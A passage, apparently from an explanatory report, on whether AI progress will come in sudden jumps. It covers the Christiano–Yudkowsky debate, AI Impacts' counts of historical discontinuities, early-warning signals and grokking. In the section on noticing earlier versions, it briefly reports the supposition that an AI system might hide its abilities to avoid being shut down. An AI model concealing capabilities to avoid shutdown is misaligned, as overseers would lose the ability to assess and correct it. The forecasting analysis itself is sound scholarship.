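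Christiano replied that people had neglected these areas for good reasons. Few tried to build aeroplanes because the first ones would be worth little, and by the time aeroplanes mattered, an industry was improving them. Individuals and small teams had written most Go programs, so a large laboratory could overtake them quickly.

Christiano accepted that DeepMind had moved far ahead of earlier work on Go. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself, about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five. After adjusting for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, Christiano judged that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend. But he did not expect the same in a field with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, where people would already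 have found most of the easy improvements. He said his view would be more like Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

The history of flight fits this explanation only partly. Langley had a large government grant before 1903, but the money went into a powerful engine when the missing component was control. More funding raises the chance that somebody will find the missing component, though not necessarily the best-funded team.

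Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden advance was human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, but only humans build nuclear reactors. The human line split from the chimpanzee line about 7 million years ago, which is recent compared with the 500 million years since the first complex animals. Alexander calculated that an equivalent fraction of AI's history would be about one year, though he called the comparison forced.

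Christiano answered that natural selection had not been optimizing chimpanzees for technological ability, so even a simple change that would have improved it could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it sets up a sales department. Its sales would then shoot up, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their products useful, so they should find such changes early.

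Yudkowsky still took the example to show that a fairly small change to a brain can bring a great many abilities at once. Christiano's answer is a good reason not to expect such a large step in AI just because evolution produced one. But it does not rule out a similar change to AI systems that nobody has found yet.

### Is there always a worse version first?

Yudkowsky's objection to the second premise, which is close to Kremer's model, is that a system with 95% of the technology may have much less than 10% of the effect. An hour before Fermi's team started its chain reaction in Chicago, its pile was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wrights built prototypes before the 1903 machine, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

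Christiano asked for an example of a technology, other than nuclear weapons, that had changed the world as suddenly, and Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that somebody had to improve it enormously before it was important.

He thought even the atomic bomb was less sudden than it looks. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He estimated that it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars for nuclear weapons to become a big improvement in destruction per dollar. He still regarded them as the most extreme case that seemed plausible for AI. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) goes further, arguing that comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons reliably leads to wrong predictions because no single level of AI capability has special significance.

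These replies work best when the metric is value for money. The first atomic bomb was far more powerful than any earlier bomb, and a government that wanted to destroy a city with one aircraft would not have cared much about the cost per tonne.

The most important case for both men was AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compared it to the nuclear pile passing its critical point. Christiano replied by asking how long an AI system would need to make itself vastly more capable without human help. If one system could do it in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month, and so would have got there first. He expected AI to take over the work when it was about as fast as human researchers. If AI's output had been doubling every year until then, the next doublings might take six months, then three.

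Christiano and Yudkowsky narrowed their disagreement to a question about dates. Both accepted that a system needing two years to transform itself would come before a system needing only two hours. Christiano thought the slower system would come more than two years earlier, so it would finish before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be shorter than that.

Christiano guessed that the time needed would fall by about half each year. At that rate, it would take 13 years to go from two years to two hours, so the slower system would easily win. For the faster one to win, the time would have to halve roughly every eight weeks or less. Nobody had measured this rate directly, because nobody had built a system that could improve itself without help.

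### Would anyone notice the worse version?

The third premise is that people would notice and use the earlier versions. Yudkowsky gave several reasons why they might not. A self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations is worth almost nothing, because it cannot safely drive on ordinary roads. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes much longer, so a faster design program would hardly help. An AI system might also hide its abilities if it expects people to shut it down. The economy could therefore keep growing at its usual rate while the technology changed a great deal.

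Christiano thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. Companies can use AI in chip design, factories, solar panels, mining equipment and data centres with much less official approval than they need for medicines or housing. They can also use it for AI research itself.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a forecast about Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program, which was then a few weeks old. Christiano thought it was still useless to working programmers. He guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

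The later growth of the AI industry supports the third premise. Companies sold early, unreliable versions of their systems to millions of people, and investors noticed. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' revenue has grown much faster than the annual doubling Christiano guessed for Codex. But the revenue built up over several years and did not come from one surprise product.

They also disagreed about what to measure. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had improved by about one stone (the usual unit of handicap) a year since 1980. On this scale, a program that could beat the best human arrived only slightly early, and the large lead came afterwards. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the scale in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated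 from 2014, before AlphaGo played its first match against a professional.

That answers the charge of hindsight, but people in 2014 still had to know that this was the graph to watch. Alexander imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. The jump from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a slightly better test score, while the jump from 66 to 200 transforms society. Afterwards somebody works out the right metric and finds that progress was steady.

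### Cheat codes and balanced games

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compared two kinds of history to two kinds of video game. In one, somebody keeps finding a cheat code that makes them almost a god until everybody else learns it, and 50 years later somebody finds another. In the other, which is well balanced, a level 100 player easily beats a level 1 player, but gaining a single level never makes anyone invincible against players one level below.

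Bensinger thought everyone in the discussion would agree that human history looks more like the balanced game. But he added that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, when humans did it. It was as if players had never found a cheat code themselves but had heard of a character who seemed to have used one. In his view, what a new kind of mind could do depends on how it works, and the record of steam engines and telescopes is very little help in predicting it, just as that record would have been little help in 1800 in predicting the power of a nuclear bomb.

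Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was more willing to start from history. If about one technology in 20 has had a sudden and very large effect, then 5% is a reasonable first estimate for the next one, and details about that technology can raise or lower it. Knowing that a bomb would use entirely new physics should raise it a lot. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, since future systems might just be larger versions of present ones. AI Impacts similarly found none of the arguments strong enough to make a large jump seem more likely in AI than in other technologies.

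So Bensinger and Shah could agree about the past and still make different forecasts. The balanced-game view is good evidence about an ordinary new product but weaker evidence about a technology that works in a new way. The participants could not agree on whether AI was such a technology.

### Where the two sides part

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected large jumps in neglected areas, but disagreed about whether the decisive work on AI would happen in such an area. Christiano expected it to happen in the middle of a huge industry, where many companies would already be making money from nearly the same thing. Yudkowsky thought it could easily be an odd prototype at the edge of that industry, with a thousandth of its budget.

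Christiano and Yudkowsky also cared about different metrics. Christiano usually measured how useful AI was, by its revenue or its effect on the economy. Yudkowsky looked at what the most capable prototype could do, whether or not anyone was allowed to sell it. The abilities of the best prototype could jump even if AI's usefulness had risen smoothly for years.

This made the debate hard to settle with evidence. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing past events as victories but would not say in advance what would count against him. If a view allows for both stagnation and a sudden leap, neither outcome is strong evidence for it.

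Christiano's forecasts were easier to test, and at least one was wrong. He expected competitors to erode the chip maker Nvidia's large profit margins, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies that benefited from AI. He was willing to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. A company can evidently stay ahead for years in a well-funded, competitive field, which counts against the idea that heavy investment soon closes every gap.

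The two also forecast how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gave a more direct test. Christiano's original prediction is still unresolved because the world economy has not yet doubled in four years or in one.

### A future change of method in AI

The argument has continued now that AI companies have a method that works. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, argued in 2025 that large language models would not lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He expected superintelligence to come from a different method, closer to how the human brain learns. He thought this method would look unimpressive until somebody got its essential parts working together, and that going from the first striking results to superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or fewer.

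Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assumed a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. Many of them would agree, if asked, that the methods might change, but would answer every other question as if the methods would stay the same. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolation, since trends in language model performance provide little evidence about methods that have not yet appeared in the data.

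Greenblatt, who replied to Byrnes, gave about a 3% chance that a small team using the computing power of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought a large jump of some kind was more likely. He put the chance of a new method or idea suddenly adding at least two years' worth of AI progress at about 10% before AI could do all AI research, and at about 20% before extremely capable superintelligence.

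His reasons were close to Christiano's. The first version of a new method is usually poor, and early versions of important technologies tend to need a lot of computing power, which favours large companies over small teams. He also thought language models might well be enough. He estimated that if AI able to do all AI research arrived before 2035, there was about a 65% chance it would be mainly a scaled-up language model.

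Since then, systems based on language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics and helped to speed up AI research at Anthropic. That is further than many sceptics expected them to get without a new method. But Byrnes's claim was about superintelligence, so it could still be right.

Greenblatt also estimated how much the AI boom should change people's minds. Christiano's view implied that massive investment would come before the most powerful systems, while the sudden view implied almost nothing about investment. Greenblatt therefore thought the investment favoured the gradual view by about two to one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now be about 33% sure of the sudden one, but someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure.

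## How often jumps occur in the history of technology

Shah's figure of one technology in 20 was only an example. Measuring the actual rate requires counting the jumps in the records of many technologies. The most detailed count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small group of researchers kept extending until 2020. To learn how likely AI was to advance suddenly, they examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages.

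### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers compared each new record with the trend up to the previous record. In their example, a metric had been rising by 2 a year and reached 600 five years ago. A new development now raises it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the metric is 95 years ahead of the trend.

Because of this subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its trend in one step does not count as having jumped. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. The researchers counted a single fast step as a jump, but after two in a row they usually started a new, steeper trend.

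They counted a lead of at least ten years as a jump and a lead of at least 100 years as a *large* jump. One of them then judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. For example, in 1876 the new spire of Rouen Cathedral made it about 4 metres taller than any other freestanding structure at the time. The height of the tallest structures had risen so slowly over thousands of years that this counted as 307 years of progress, but the researchers did not consider the jump robust.

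### Ten jumps of more than a century

Twenty of the 38 trends (53%) had at least one jump, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. The researchers found 88 jumps altogether. Only 14 were large and robust, and some of those were the same event measured in different ways. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events behind them:

| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of the trend |
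|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
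| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy of explosives per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

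Over more than a thousand years, the strongest explosives went from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to almost twice, doubling about every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That increase took 11 more doublings, or nearly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

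*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the strength of nuclear weapons kept rising steeply, reaching 5 million times that of TNT by 1960. This jump was a separate event from Fermi's pile passing its critical point. Bombs also need a chain reaction, but the jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones.

The 1987 jump also came from a surprise in basic physics. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance if it is cold enough. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 in 1973, and theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and a year later a related ceramic did so at 93. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the 58-kelvin rise between the two ceramics would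 have taken 141 years.

Two of the ten jumps, both in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, came from thresholds. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 48 km/h, roughly the speed of the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes became faster for another 16 years before a converted bomber had the range to cross. It did so in 1919, four times as fast as the fastest liner. The second jump came from ballistic missiles, which coast for most of their flight and so need a speed of about 13,000 km/h to cross at all. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that the first one to cross would break the record by a huge margin.

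Other jumps came from people with unusual aims. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 120 km away, accepting a small payload and poor accuracy to get that range. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the Great Eastern about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money for years.

The first transatlantic telegraph worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was still far faster than a steamship for a 140-character message, since the ship needed more than a week, but the ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

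On average, large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but accounted for 14% of its total progress.

### Famous advances that were not large jumps

Chess programs improved steadily between 1984 and 2018. Their largest departure from the trend came in 2008, when they were four years ahead of it. According to AI Impacts, this happened because the Swedish association that rated the programs moved some of them to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared on its list.

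AlexNet is a more surprising absence, because it persuaded most researchers in image recognition to switch to neural networks. In the ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs, every entry in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25% of the images wrong. AlexNet got 16.4% wrong in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four on a logarithmic scale, and six if progress is measured by the inverse of the error rate. But the trend is based on only two earlier years of results, so this case is weak evidence that image recognition progressed smoothly.

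Penicillin produced no jump in any measure of syphilis that the researchers could check. American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of earlier machines in how much cotton it could clean per worker, but the data are poor, and American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it. The capacity of communication cables and the energy of particle accelerators followed their trends closely throughout.

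### Features jump more than performance

The researchers also sorted their metrics by what they measured. A *feature* is something good about a product or material that is not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* metric comes close to measuring what users want, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with any jump | Trends with a large jump |
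|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

If large jumps were as common in performance metrics as in product features, the chance of finding none in six independent trends would be about one in a thousand. But the sample is not random, and performance is harder to measure, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

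One likely reason for the difference is that designers can improve a feature by giving up something else, as the German army did with the Paris Gun, but they cannot raise overall performance that way. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests another reason, which is that people search hard for improvements in the things they care most about. This is close to Christiano's argument for small steps.

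Nuclear weapons raised explosive energy per unit of weight by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but they may not have improved energy per dollar at all. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate about $5,600. The comparison is rough because the figures for the older explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

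### Changes of slope

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. These are four of the changes:

| Metric | What came at about the same time | Rate before | Rate after |
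|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press, 1400s | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, 1943 | 0.5% a year | 90% a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-powered cars, 1960s | 3 km/h a year | 264 km/h a year |
| Highest superconducting temperature | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |

The change in book production lasted for centuries. Output roughly doubled every century before the press and grew about fivefold every century afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* suggests that the causes of growth also changed. In the Middle Ages, the number of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns explain about 60% of the variation in production per person. After printing made books cheap, more people bought them and learned to read, and larger print runs lowered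 the price further.

Light intensity also kept its new pace for about 65 years, as lasers became more powerful. The land speed record did not keep its new pace for long, rising from 967 km/h in 1965 to only 1,228 km/h by 1997, a gain of about 8 km/h a year.

The superconductor figure combines a sudden jump with a faster rate of progress afterward. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) starts the faster trend at 35 kelvin in 1986, so its average of 5.7 kelvin a year includes the leap to 93 kelvin the following year. The record was around 125 kelvin in 1988 and just over 130 in 1993. Progress in those five years was faster than before 1986 but much slower than the average. A forecaster who applied the average from 1988 onward would have expected more than 150 kelvin by 1993.

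### Thin data and the choice of curve

Old records are often too sparse to show whether progress was sudden. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but perhaps only because nobody has found records of the machines in between. The historian who compiled English book prices found just 32 price quotations from before 1450. For book production, there is only one figure per century until 1500, so the researchers could not tell a sudden rise from one spread over decades. They measured a jump of 180 years at the time of the printing press but did not count it as robust.

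The choice of curve can matter even when the data are good. The British Royal Navy's largest warships grew from about 1,500 tons of cargo capacity in 1637 to nearly 9,000 in 1876. Their capacity jumped 11 times, by up to 77 years, when measured against linear and exponential trends. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found that a *hyperbola*, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a particular date, fits the same records well. None of the jumps reaches ten years against that curve.

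The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend in cargo capacity but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. This smaller lead does not make the hyperbola the better forecast. The hyperbola implies infinitely large ships in about 1869, so a ship's lead over it cannot exceed the time left until then, which was 11 years for the Great Eastern. Ship size did not go on to explode as the hyperbola implied.

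Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives a third figure for the Great Eastern, 41 years early, because no other ship was longer until 1899. This method needs no assumption about the curve, but nobody could have used it in 1858 because it depends on what shipbuilders did next.

Sempere also studied the time people need to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if travel time falls by the same number of hours each year, but 27.5 years ahead if it falls by the same percentage. Subtracting the same number of hours each year would eventually give negative travel times, so the percentage is the more sensible choice here.

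AI Impacts' main result mostly holds after the change of curve. The Royal Navy's warships accounted for about a fifth of the 88 jumps, but none of the large ones. Without the warships, product features still average about four jumps per trend. Also removing the large jump from each of the two trends that include the Great Eastern lowers the share of trends with a large robust jump from 32% to 26%.

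### Slow fields and fast fields

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes slow fields look more prone to them. Before 1945, explosives improved by about 0.1% a year, so a new compound 12% stronger than the last record would have counted as a large jump, even though few users would have called it revolutionary.

The same standard is almost impossible to meet in a fast field. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, so getting ten years ahead of that trend would require a sudden drop by a factor of about 138 billion. A method that made AI a thousand times cheaper overnight would be less than three years ahead and would not appear in AI Impacts' count. AlexNet's score is modest partly because it is measured against a field that was already improving quickly.

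### How the trends were selected

The main weakness of the 32% figure is that the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They collected around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, partly by searching for abrupt-looking graphs. They also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, according to Discover magazine. They did not finish investigating around 50 of the suggestions, often because they could not find the data. AI Impacts warns that the resulting set is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps.

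The researchers therefore treat their figures as a loose upper limit for similar trends. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers often examined only part of a trend's history and could have missed jumps at other times, but this error is probably smaller.

The 38 trends also overlap. Three of the 12 with a large robust jump are different measures of the height of structures, and all three jumped with the Pyramid of Djoser. But counting areas instead of trends raises the share, since nine of the 21 areas, or 43%, had at least one such jump.

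### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

Sempere later tried to remove the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which other people had made for another purpose. Sempere read about each one, usually just its Wikipedia article, and judged that progress had included a jump in 19 cases, might have in 13 and probably had not in 18. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) seemed to have had a big jump.

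This sample is better, but the test is looser because Sempere measured no trends. He admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. Wikipedia's editors may also be more likely to write about a technology that changed suddenly.

To compare the result with AI Impacts' figure, Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. AI Impacts' earlier work provides a small check on this guess. It had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as plausible big jumps and found large robust jumps in three of them. If the same share held for all 12, the figure would be about 10%.

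Sempere also estimated how long a technology takes to make its first big jump. The wait, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if later, ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88. Technologies that do jump therefore have roughly a 1% chance a year of making their first one. If only a tenth of technologies ever jump, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

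### Steps instead of S-curves

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) examines 14 technologies from four markets. Their performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then improved sharply, in a series of irregular steps. Rival technologies sometimes crossed in performance more than once, and sometimes never. These results conflict with the theory the paper tested, which is popular in business research. It holds that a new technology improves along a single S-shaped curve that starts below the old technology, crosses it once and ends above it.

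Sood and Tellis give lighting as one example. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years, and arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years, overtook them. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

Sood and Tellis later worked with two statisticians on a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which treats progress as alternating between sudden improvements and pauses. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, using an average of about 32 years of data per technology. The model gave better forecasts than the usual smooth curves.

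Most of these steps would not count as jumps for AI Impacts, even though the results seem to imply that jumps are the normal form of progress. Suppose a technology's performance doubles in one step every ten years, from 100 to 200 to 400. Buyers see no improvement for a decade and then a sudden one. But the long-run trend predicts one doubling per decade, so each step is zero years ahead of the trend.

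Sood and Tellis show that a single technology often progresses unevenly over a few years, so a flat period is weak evidence that it has stopped improving. AI Impacts and Sempere instead asked how often progress goes far beyond what the longer trend would predict.

### The base rate that survives

AI Impacts' 32% is best read as an upper limit on the share of technologies that had a large robust jump at some point in their recorded history. Sempere's 8% is a more reasonable central estimate. Even if all of Sempere's judgements were correct, 4 cases out of 50 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Shah's illustrative 5% is within that range.

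The yearly rate is less certain. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged them, which gave 0.1% a year, the same as Sempere's figure. But when it divided the total number of jumps by the total number of years across all trends, it got only about 0.02%, because a few trends go back thousands of years with hardly any data. If one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has one in 10,000, their separate rates of 1% and 0.01% average about 0.5%, but two jumps in 10,100 years make a rate of only 0.02%. The 0.1% rate is more relevant to a modern technology, since most of the known jumps happened after 1800. It gives about a 1% chance of a jump over ten years.

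Jumps of at least ten years are more common. Sixteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends (42%) had a robust jump of this size, but the same selection bias affects this figure, and nobody has measured how often such jumps occur in a neutral sample.

AI has too few cases for a base rate of its own. The investigation included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. Go would have been a borderline case, since Christiano's adjusted estimate put DeepMind's program about ten years ahead of the trend. Including it could have changed the record from no jumps in two trends to one in three.

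## Measurable signs before a sudden change

A forecaster who uses a base rate of about 1% per decade gives every technology the same chance of a jump in every decade. To do better, the forecaster needs something measurable that changes shortly before a jump. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signs in the fluctuations of systems that might suddenly collapse, and computer scientists have looked for them inside neural networks that are about to acquire an ability.

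### Slow recovery near a critical point

The first approach starts from an effect called *critical slowing down*. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that a system nearing a critical point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, even though its state may hardly change.

Suppose the fish stock in a lake stays near 1,000 tonnes because growth balances the catch, but collapses if it falls below 400 tonnes. Growth also balances the catch at exactly 400 tonnes, but the slightest disturbance would upset that balance. Between the two levels, the stock grows back towards 1,000 tonnes.

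If people catch more fish, the two levels move closer together, perhaps to 800 and 600 tonnes. Net growth is zero at both levels, so it can't get far above zero between them, and the stock takes longer to recover from a bad year. In the simplest model, the speed of recovery is proportional to the gap between the levels, so when the gap shrinks from 600 tonnes to 200, recovery takes three times as long. When the levels meet, the stock stops recovering and collapses.

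Most real systems suffer small disturbances all the time, so an observer can look for slow recovery in their ordinary fluctuations. Let yₙ be the deviation from the normal level at the nth measurement. In a simple model,

yₙ₊₁ = a × yₙ + noise

where a is the share of a deviation that remains at the next measurement. If the noise has variance s² and the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V is the same at every measurement. This means that V = a²V + s², which gives

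V = s² / (1 − a²)

As a approaches 1, disturbances pile up faster than they fade:

| a | Variance of the fluctuations, in units of s² | Measurements until half of a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

Two trends can therefore serve as early-warning signals. The fluctuations get larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call higher *autocorrelation*. In one simulation of a harvested population, the autocorrelation rose from 0.76 far from the critical point to 0.90 near it, and the typical fluctuation grew almost sixfold.

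Fermi's team relied on a similar effect when it counted neutrons in the Chicago pile, since the influence of each source neutron lasted longer as k approached 1. But the team understood the physics well enough to calculate when the pile would become critical. In a less well-understood system, rising variance doesn't show when the change will come, and a random disturbance may trigger it well before the critical point.

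### One lake and many false alarms

The clearest success is an experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after the change had begun.

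Historical evidence also looks impressive. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined, including the cooling that covered Antarctica in ice about 34 million years ago.

However, the researchers had picked those eight periods because they knew an abrupt change had followed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead. They simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so that a population could collapse only by chance, and 266 did. When they looked only at the period before these collapses, they often found rising variance and autocorrelation, even though no population had been approaching a critical point.

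A population needs a run of bad luck to collapse by chance. During the run, each measurement is a little lower than the last, so successive measurements are similar, and the population moves unusually far from its normal level. In this case, both signals appear only because the collapse has already begun. If the bad luck had ended, the population would most likely have recovered.

The title refers to a mistake prosecutors sometimes make. Evidence that would be very unlikely if a given person were innocent doesn't show that the person is probably guilty, because in a large city several innocent people may fit it. Similarly, a sign that appears before most collapses is weak evidence of a coming collapse if it also appears at many other times.

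How often a sign appears without a jump matters a great deal when jumps are rare. Suppose that about 10 in 1,000 technologies jump in a given decade, and that a sign appears before 90% of jumps but also in 10% of the decades without one. Among 1,000 technologies, the sign will appear for about 9 that jump and 99 that don't, so a technology that shows it has only about an 8% chance of jumping. If the sign appeared in just 1% of the decades without a jump, the chance would be about 48%.

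Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never change abruptly. Other systems change abruptly without warning, for example because a rare extreme event pushes them into a new state.

Observations in nature have been less encouraging than the lake experiment. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the signals were of limited use even for lakes. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports no warning signals in either bird species, but adds that it is unclear how well such signals work in natural populations. Conservation managers have to act before they can check which populations collapsed, unlike people running simulations.

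### Why technology metrics rarely meet the conditions

Early-warning signals based on slow recovery can detect a change only when some condition slowly weakens a stable equilibrium. According to the 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, detection also depends on long records, accurate measurements and observations frequent enough to capture each recovery. Most technology metrics do not meet several of these requirements.

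First, a metric such as cost per watt has no normal level to return to. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technological progress, every shock is permanent, so a equals 1 in every year. An analyst looking for slow recovery would find it throughout the record and might announce a critical point at any time.

The records are also too short. The typical error in an estimate of a from n measurements is about √((1 − a²)/n). Suppose a rises from 0.5 in the first 15 years of a record to 0.7 in the next 15. The typical error in the difference between the two estimates is about 0.29, which is larger than the rise of 0.2. Detecting the rise with reasonable confidence would take about 250 yearly measurements, but Nagy and colleagues' longest record covered 39 years.

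Finally, many jumps have causes that don't produce such signs. The strength of conventional explosives did not begin to fluctuate in 1944 as the Manhattan Project got closer to a bomb. The new superconductors of 1986 and 1987 came from a discovery, and the old ones showed no sign of it beforehand.

Even a sign that worked might stop working once people acted on it. Scheffer and colleagues note that traders in financial markets profit from any pattern that predicts prices, and their trading soon removes the pattern. If investors had a reliable sign that a technology was about to advance suddenly, they would presumably invest earlier and change when the advance happened.

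### Grokking

A neural network in training is easier to study than a technology. Researchers can measure it thousands of times, examine any part of it and train it again from the start.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that some small networks learn in two widely separated stages. A network first memorises its training examples and answers them perfectly. Its accuracy on new examples stays low through a long period of further training, then rises sharply. They called this *grokking*, from a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

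The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the task with 55 + 71 on a clock of 113 hours. The total is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network is trained on sums with their answers but is not given the rule. At first it can answer only the sums it has memorised, and later it can answer sums that were not in its training examples.

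Someone who followed only the test accuracy would see a stalled field suddenly take off, long after the training accuracy alone would have suggested that the network had learned everything.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, a simple statistical method that fits a straight-line relationship. They also showed that the choice of training settings can lengthen or remove the delay before a model generalizes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that delays with different causes can produce similar learning curves, so the curve alone is a poor guide to the cause.

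### Measures that moved before test accuracy

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular addition and worked out how it computed the answers.

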